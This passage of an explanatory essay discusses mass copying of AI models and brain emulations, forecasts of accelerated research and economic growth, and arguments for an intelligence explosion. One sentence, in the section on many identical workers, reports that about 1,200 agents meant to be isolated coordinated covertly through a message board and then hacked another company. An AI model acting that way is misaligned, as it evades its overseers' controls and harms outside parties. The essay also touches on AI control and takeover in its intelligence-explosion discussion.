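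His main example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy may agree to another copy for the same reason. If even a few lawyers think this way and nobody stops them, they will keep agreeing to copies until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any one of them will accept. There will then be more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of the same woman, and many of the original lawyers will have lost their jobs.

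The economics carries over to AI models fairly well, except that a model doesn't set its own wage. The lawyer's copies stop multiplying when the next one would no longer find life worth living, but a model's owner can keep adding copies until another copy's work would be worth no more than the compute it uses. In a competitive market, the price of any work a model can do as well as a person should then fall towards the cost of running the model, which could be far below what any person could live on.

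Hanson later expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of emulations, including how fast its economy might grow. A review at Econlib (2016) accepted the technology for the sake of argument but criticized Hanson for not reasoning rigorously from it. The dispute matters because much of the scenario depends on what copies would choose to do. The lawyer's story requires only a few people willing to be copied on hard terms, which is plausible, but governments would also have to allow it.

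In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion for the group's sake. He called these groups superorganisms. Although an ordinary employee is unlikely to die for a company, a copy might accept deletion if it cared about its group's success and knew that others almost identical to it would go on. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, who summarise his argument on the forum LessWrong, attribute most of the groups' advantages to the ease of duplicating members and preserving those with useful traits. Shulman thought that superorganisms might override human values, but also that they might help solve problems of global coordination.

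### How close emulation is

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical requirements for brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues use the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either remember the holiday or know that it had forgotten it.

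To build a working model of a brain, researchers have to record what the living brain does, map its wiring after death and combine the two. Zanichelli and colleagues report large advances in all three since 2008. The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording is further behind. No one has yet captured every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. The worm's head swings so much when it crawls that the software loses track of the cells.

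In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 chips. They had to guess how the neurons connected, using an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. A fruit fly model from Berkeley, published the same year, used a real wiring diagram of all 140,000 neurons. When the researchers fed it simulated sugar, its activity resembled a real fly's reasonably well, but it couldn't fly, learn or court a mate.

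Progress since then has mostly been with small animals. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, describes a supercomputer simulation of a whole mouse cortex. In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, but its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the result "very much a work-in-progress". In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Stanford researchers now want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they plan to collect over five years, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful. Even a successful twin could be only a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's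 sense, matching the recordings without reproducing what caused them.

Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they wouldn't have any particular person's memories or personality. Emulating a specific person, such as the lawyer in Hanson's example, would take even longer.

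Running an emulation would also take a lot of computing hardware. Hanson assumed 10¹⁵ instructions a second. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the requirement several hundred times higher, even after allowing for generous savings, and finds that memory is a tighter limit than speed. It estimates that one emulation running in real time would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s. At 20,000 each, the 480,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates could run 7 million digital workers would run 24 emulations. Each emulation could in principle do everything a person can, which the digital workers can't, but that hardly makes up for the difference in numbers. Most current brain models also can't form new memories, because they leave out the slow changes in connections through which brains learn.

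Emulation is therefore unlikely to be the first source of a copied workforce. According to the memo, it would probably take a year or more to fix, stain and scan brain tissue, and to test the method on mice first, even if a superintelligent system took over the research. By then, a great many copies of the AI would already exist.

### A million workers with the same blind spot

If a model misunderstands a statistical test, so will every copy, including the ones checking the work, whereas a human engineer's colleague may notice the mistake. Hanson thought that reduced variety of thought would put large families of copies at a disadvantage in creative trades. In contract law it might help, because customers would know exactly what they were getting. In research, identical workers are well suited to running an experiment a thousand times with small changes, but not to finding the flaw in an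 assumption that everyone shares.

An operator can make copies behave differently by giving them different instructions, documents and jobs. Evans and colleagues think a single model can already supply some useful disagreement. They studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the models' written reasoning resembles a debate, in which they raise different viewpoints and use them to question and check one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, but it increased when training rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues attribute the models' advantage on hard problems to this internal debate, citing experiments in which they deliberately encouraged it.

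They draw a much broader conclusion, that intelligence has always been social and that the familiar idea of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the economy, but the accounting system could do things no single scribe could. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They think this will require institutions with defined roles, much as a court needs a judge and a jury regardless of who fills those roles.

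This is a good argument against imagining a lone genius, but a weaker one against rapid change, because a million copies of one model are already a kind of society, and Evans and colleagues themselves expect an intelligence explosion. Their experiments show that debate helps a model reason, but not that a million copies would correct each other's errors as well as a million different people would. Viewpoints that come from the same weights may all lack the same knowledge.

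Organising the copies would also be difficult. A thousand workers can form 499,500 pairs, so they can't all consult each other about everything. Companies deal with this through managers and departments, and copies could do the same. They would have some advantages, such as being able to hand over a complete record of their work instead of a summary. But copies with the same information tend to have the same ideas, so without careful direction many would repeat each other's work. Evans and colleagues note that social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and conflict affect groups, and that almost nobody has applied the results to AI reasoning. Agents can coordinate to some extent even when nobody wants them to, which matters for human control. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a makeshift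 message board to coordinate before hacking into another company.

### Many average researchers or one outstanding one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the usual economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model adds up research effort as if it were interchangeable, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because a thousand students could run far more experiments than Radford but might never think of the most useful ones.

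Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of improvement. An efficiency improvement lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, which is like adding copies. A capability improvement lets AI do research tasks that it couldn't do before. Extra copies speed up only the work that AI can already do, and as that work gets faster, the remaining tasks increasingly limit the pace of research. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that their own estimate, which counts researcher-equivalents, understates the value of a more capable model if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

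GPT-5's results on FrontierMath are a small example of this. Extra tries at each problem helped a good deal at first and then hardly at all, and only newer models got much further. Mathematics is also well suited to using many copies, because the answers are easy to check. But a thousand proposed research directions may be of little use to someone who can't tell which one is good.

One answer is to leave that choice to a person. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical brilliant researcher with many automated juniors, who test more variations on the researcher's ideas than any human team could. This would make the best researchers far more productive without requiring a model as original as they are. But such researchers are limited in number, and each can read only so many results in a day.

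The objection is also much weaker if a model ever reaches Radford's level. Human organisations have to hire mostly average people because outstanding ones are rare, but nobody would make a million copies of an average model when a better one was available at a similar price. The choice between many researchers and excellent ones would then largely disappear, though it would still be a problem that the excellent ones all thought alike.

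### Identity, votes and welfare

A tax office might halt a thousand AI assistants at the end of the season to save electricity. If the assistants have experiences, it may matter a great deal whether the office keeps or deletes them, and whether their months of work were pleasant. Nobody knows how to tell whether AI models have experiences. The question is less puzzling for brain emulations, which would act as if they had feelings because the original person did, and Hanson expected many people to believe them. He worried that a thief who stole one upload could force millions of copies to work as slaves. He also asked which copies a court should punish for a crime committed by one of them, since the others might share every memory up to an hour before it. If every copy can vote, anyone who can afford enough hardware can win an election, but if a thousand copies share one vote, beings who may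 have gone on to lead quite different lives no longer have their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that minds which cost little to create and can flourish on few resources might together have a stronger moral claim to those resources than humans do, and they look for arrangements under which both could live well.

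## Faster science, technology and economic growth

Copies of a human-level model could work on any subject people study, not only AI. Some forecasters expect them to make a century's worth of discoveries in about a decade, and the world economy to grow ten times as fast as it does now. Many economists expect much less, because the work that AI can't speed up would hold back the rest.

### A century in a decade

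The best-known forecast of this kind is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works by itself for days or weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects it to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would achieve in 50 to 100, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thinks this could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan.

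Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his view that major discoveries, made roughly once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. These are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that more talent would bring such discoveries sooner, since a small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. By his account, CRISPR was discovered in bacteria 25 years before it was used to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

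He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some discoveries do need earlier ones, and because experiments take time and often fail. A hundred years of progress in one year would require nearly everything to work on the first attempt, including the animal experiments and the new microscopes.

His evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery tend to get better laboratories, students and funding, which may help them make another. Biologists were also making progress in the years before CRISPR editing. They noticed the repeating stretches of DNA in 1987, but didn't show until 2007 that the repeats help bacteria fight viruses, and they needed laboratory work to show it.

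In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion by counting research effort. To convey the scale, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing capacity for running it grows about 2.5-fold, so together these trends could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as about 600 times faster than human growth, which compares an increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. The gap is smaller, though still enormous, if one counts doublings.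 At those rates, human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take far more than ten times the research effort, because later discoveries are usually harder than earlier ones and people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. By a rough calculation, research effort growing at 4% a year would reach about 50 times its present level after a century. Doing the last part of that research in a tenth of the time would take ten times as much effort again, or about 500 times the present level, and some duplication would push the figure higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow by a factor of 600 or more over the decade, a little less than one doubling a year.

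Even their cautious scenario easily exceeds that. It assumes that AI matches the whole human research effort at the point when training runs can grow no further, and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Better algorithms and more chips still multiply the amount of research AI can do fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In their model, this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

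The model's main weakness is that it treats thinking as a substitute for everything else research needs. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times more effort than the model suggests. They don't derive that factor, and perhaps no factor would be large enough for a field that is waiting for a new telescope. They reply that progress is an average across fields, so medicine could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced quickly. They also think that with so much thinking available, scientists would plan each experiment much better and get more out of old data. Those are reasonable points, but a century of progress in mathematics and simulation would be very different from the century of progress that produced antibiotics and jet aircraft.

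### When labour can be manufactured

Economists usually treat output as depending on labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology. A bakery that keeps buying ovens without hiring bakers soon gets little from each new oven. A country has the same problem, because it can turn this year's output into next year's machinery but not into next year's workers, who take about 20 years to raise.

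Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* considers what would happen if a machine could make instant copies of people, an idea borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. In a simple version of the argument, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles food production, so there are now eight units, enough for eight people. The population grows to eight, and those eight people have eight new ideas. The easy ideas are gone, so each new one raises production by only 50%, but together they raise it to 205 units, enough for 205 people, and so on.

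Karnofsky thinks something like this loop drove the long acceleration of the world economy, although researchers dispute how well the historical data fit. More output supported more people, who had more ideas. Then, as people became richer, they had fewer children, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Copying people would restore the link between output and population. He thinks the economy, which now doubles every few decades, could then double every year or even every month until it ran short of something like energy or space.

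Chips that run a human-level model would have much the same effect as the Duplicator, because buying them would be a way of buying workers. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, calculates how much difference this might make. With the symbols changed slightly, his steady growth rate is

growth = (t + l × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − k − c).

Here t is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The other letters measure how much output depends on labour (l), computers (c) and all other capital (k). Hanson sets t at 1% and n at 1.5%, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. He gives labour a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Before machines can replace people, growth is then

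(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year,

and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do human jobs, labour's weight moves to computers, so l becomes 0 and c becomes 0.27:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year.

In this scenario, the economy doubles every 18 months. The fraction's numerator is about five times as large, because workers get cheaper as fast as computers do. Its denominator is about half as large, because the economy can use its output to buy more of what it needs to produce. If all the weights are a fifth higher, and technology grows slightly more slowly to keep the starting growth rate the same, Hanson gets a doubling time of less than six months. If people keep some jobs, so that labour's weight falls only to 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

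The model's growth estimates are conservative in one respect, because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however many AI researchers there are. When Hanson lets technology improve with experience, even a small shift from human labour to machines makes growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Other assumptions favour faster growth. Factories appear instantly and never wear out, and computer prices keep halving indefinitely. The model also assumes that a large amount of one input can make up for a shortage of another, so the few jobs that remain human slow growth only a little. Most of the economists' objections concern that assumption.

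Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth, which they define as world output in a year being at least 30% above its previous peak. They find that standard growth models generally predict this if AI can replace people in most or all jobs. It could happen even without any new technology. In one of their calculations, an economy that saves a fifth of its income grows explosively if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000 to build. If each worker cost $150,000, the economy would have to save all of its income. They think $15,000 is plausible, but their estimate relies on a guess about how much computing a brain does.

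Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and a preference for goods and services that people provide, and find none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls their review a useful thought experiment with a limited method. That seems fair. In a model where investment can produce workers, rapid growth follows almost automatically, so most of the uncertainty is about whether AI could replace labour across the whole economy.

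AI software can't by itself do physical work such as laying bricks, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to do this work eventually. Factories would build robots that mine materials, assemble more robots and build more factories. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect growth to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and then to speed up.

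### The slowest part sets the pace

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the time the other parts take. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with two years of thinking (choosing a target, designing the molecule, interpreting results) and eight years of trials. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the programme takes 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 years. If AI does it so fast that it is practically instant, the programme still takes a little over eight. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

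speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. In the drug programme p is 0.2, so even an infinitely fast thinker could make the whole programme only 1.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits how much one programme can be shortened, but not how many programmes can run side by side or how many of them succeed. If better thinking raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to five in ten, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs, although each would still take eight years. The eight years could also shrink. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he considers roughly a year per drug realistic when the effect is large. A trial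 of a drug against ageing could still take decades unless researchers found a reliable early sign of whether it worked.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors where productivity rises quickly, as it did in farming, tend to become a smaller part of the economy. Food gets cheaper, but people can only eat so much, so they spend the savings on things like schooling and haircuts, where productivity rises slowly. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one of the paper's examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Almost every task ends up automated, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

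Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how strong this effect could be. They imagine that AI can do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts while the rest of the economy stays as it is. GDP then grows by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of the economy those tasks account for now, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Whenever σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, is about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

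That gain is small for something close to human-level AI, but it depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, GDP would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that every displaced office worker stays idle, though many would presumably move into the remaining jobs. It covers only a one-time increase and leaves out anything an unlimited supply of researchers might invent.

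Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with AI automating research as well as ordinary production. If automation continues much as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases, growth can explode only after machines have taken over practically all of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti built their history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

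The historical record gives the economists some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a recent essay by Charles Jones, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. However, those inventions took over only some tasks and left the rest to people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people must still decide which matrix a computer should invert and which hypothesis it should test. A human-level AI could make those decisions too, so the record is a weaker guide to how it would affect growth.

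Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between AI companies and economists to the importance economists give to weak links. In a reply to Jones, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does, and therefore forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040. So the two camps disagree less about the mathematics than about how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything essential, including physical work. AI can be human-level without being able to do physical work, so the economists' smaller figures are more plausible for the years before capable robots are common.

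AI could also fit a century of medical progress into a much shorter time while the economy grew at a fairly ordinary rate. If AI helped to cure heart disease and Alzheimer's, people might gain decades of healthy life, but most of the value of those years wouldn't appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more to people than the economic growth.

### What has sped up so far

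The sharpest change so far is in finding security flaws in software, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The study, published in August, looks for changes in the overall pace of public discovery, whether or not AI gets the credit. It finds that mathematics has probably accelerated somewhat, and that attempts to make programs faster or better haven't clearly accelerated at all. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Some of its findings were:

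| Field | Measure | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Flaws reported in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Software security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Software security | Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
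| Program speed and strength | Rating gains by the chess program Stockfish | About 50 points a year | No sign of acceleration |

The figures for security flaws are fairly convincing, since developers confirm a flaw before they publish it, although many of the new ones are minor. The count of papers is a much weaker measure, because AI also makes papers easier to write. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers and abstracts up to June and found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. METR also checked five well-known lists of open problems in mathematics and found that AI had helped resolve only three of the problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed and is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable, found a counterexample in three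 or more dimensions. The other two, one of them only half resolved, came from Ben Green's list of 100, where mathematicians had been solving just under two a year. METR considered this weak evidence of acceleration. The rate of solutions to Paul Erdős's much longer list of problems seems to have risen more clearly, but the dates of the older solutions are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain. Results since August have made the case for acceleration much stronger. They include the proposed Navier–Stokes solution and, in November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

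METR followed seven long-running records for making programs faster or better, including one for training a small language model in the least time and one for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. Surprisingly, progress did not clearly accelerate on any of them. Training the small language model has become about 700 times faster since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for only a small part of that. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, that the problems may be unusually hard for it, or that AI companies may be keeping their best results secret.

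### Cheap checks and slow experiments

In some fields, answers can be checked quickly and cheaply. A program called a proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language without human judgment, and a security researcher can show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Such fields have two advantages. Developers can train models on many problems because a program can mark the answers, and researchers can let a model make thousands of attempts and keep the few that work. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good. Finding a good idea costs about $10 if each check costs a cent, but $5 million if each check is a $5,000 laboratory experiment, and the experiments may take months.

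Making results easy to check isn't enough by itself to accelerate progress. The speed records didn't accelerate, even though anyone with the right hardware can check one by running the program and timing it. METR notes that fields with a single clear measure of progress are generally those where results are easy to check, so a similar acceleration in history or psychology would be harder to detect.

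In biology, AI can speed up some steps of research, but checking the results is still slow. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. It could do this partly because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist choose a promising molecule, but someone still has to test what the molecule does in a living body. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks. Animal experiments often take months, and human trials often take years.

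AI could help such a field most by raising the share of ideas that are good. If one idea in ten were good instead of one in a thousand, the laboratory in the example would spend $50,000 on each success instead of $5 million. There is little good evidence yet of how far this has happened. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that scientists with AI assistance discovered 44% more materials. MIT has since reviewed the paper and said it should be withdrawn from public discussion, according to a comment under *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a forum post that had cited the result.

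Some sciences need data that intelligence cannot replace. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might mainly help by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

### From discovery to use

Even a confirmed discovery does little until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt them, and they compare AI with electricity. In the late nineteenth century, many factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because they kept the old layout, with shafts and belts carrying power to every machine. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines to follow the flow of work. Similarly, a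 company that gives every employee an AI assistant but keeps the same approvals and meetings may not get much more done.

The comparison may exaggerate the delay for human-level AI. Unlike an electric motor, a human-level model could read the factory's manuals, take over an existing job much as a new employee does, and then help with the reorganisation. In medicine, Amodei argues, drugs are slow to develop, but doctors and patients generally use them once regulators approve them. But a hospital would still have to decide who is responsible when an AI makes a mistake, and a government might take years to change a law that requires a human signature.

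Mathematics has its own delay, because people have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. As an example of an extreme view, METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would answer 99% of current questions in the field by the end of the year and that people would understand few of the answers. Even if progress is much slower, the worry about understanding is reasonable, because an expert can take months to read a long proof carefully and the number of experts is limited.

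In computer security, slow adoption can be dangerous. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once the developer has written a fix and users have installed it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it immediately. Jones argues similarly that weak links in the economy delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the harms sooner, since damage to one essential part can disrupt everything that depends on it. So far, attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. According to figures that METR cites from the security company VulnCheck, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. However, attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so exploitation may still catch up.

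## The case that AI improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion

An AI system that finds a better way to train AI can help to produce a better AI researcher, whereas discovering a better painkiller doesn't make a chemist better at chemistry. The better AI researcher could then find further improvements, and the case for an intelligence explosion is that this loop could accelerate until it compressed years of AI progress into months or less.

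### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good, who had worked on early computer designs with Turing, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Set out in steps, it runs:

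1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. *(Unstated)* Each new machine's gain in design ability is large enough to sustain the next gain.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

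The argument can start without step 4. If people built the ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, it should be able to design something better than itself. But improvements can continue forever without adding up to a large gain. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines in that series would never be more than about 21% above the starting point.

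Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, offers computer chess as a reason to doubt the premise. The steady rise in programs' ratings required exponential growth in both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms. If intelligence works the same way, each further gain requires multiplying the effort. But this result depends partly on the Elo rating scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes more generally that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Chess programs also weren't designing their successors, so their history isn't conclusive evidence of what would happen if they had been.

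Good also had to explain how engineers would get from human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for this. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which was too optimistic. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

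### Doublings that take half as long each time

One way to supply the missing premise is to think about speed instead of intelligence. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by the people who design them, and that AI systems running on the newest computers then take over the design work. They need two years for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total time is

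2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. Chalmers credits the general argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and this version of it to a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had used a more careful model in which the number of researchers grows. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

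Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are set to 1 at the point when artificial researchers first match human ones in number. R is the rate of spending on new artificial researchers, and A is about 0.17, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its starting size. The first equation therefore means that the same spending buys more researchers as computers get cheaper, and the second that computers get cheaper faster as the community grows. If the yearly budget would buy artificial researchers equal to a tenth of the original community at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. A budget ten times as large shortens this to about four and a half years.

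Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were no longer valid, but he still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough to produce about a century of inventions in one year. He recognised that this growth depended on computing getting exponentially cheaper, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

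The four-year sum is harder to defend, although it is easier to remember. Robin Hanson objected in a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, *Re: extropians-digest* (1996), that computer power isn't the same as smartness. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Re: Singularity* (1998) that the sum was only meant to illustrate feedback and didn't describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

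In Chalmers's example, machines produce successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent every two years of subjective time (time as the machines experience it). Ten generations would take just under four calendar years and end with machines about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. Nearly all the suddenness comes from the increase in speed. If each generation were 10% more intelligent but no faster, ten generations would take 20 years. Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually stop the series.

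### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the missing premise as a question about investment, asking how large the returns are when an AI system uses its improvements to make further ones. He introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It would die away if k was below 1 and keep growing if k was above 1. Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down.

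The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fragments. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example is useful because it separates the size of the return from the time it takes to arrive, and an intelligence explosion depends on both. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that AI resembles uranium.

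He describes what AI might look like at different values of k:

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. If returns follow the base-10 logarithm of effort, for instance, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and adding those 3 to the original effort raises the gain to only 3.001. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
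- **Just above 1, a combustion.** AI gradually takes on more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but no single system contributes more than a sliver of the progress.
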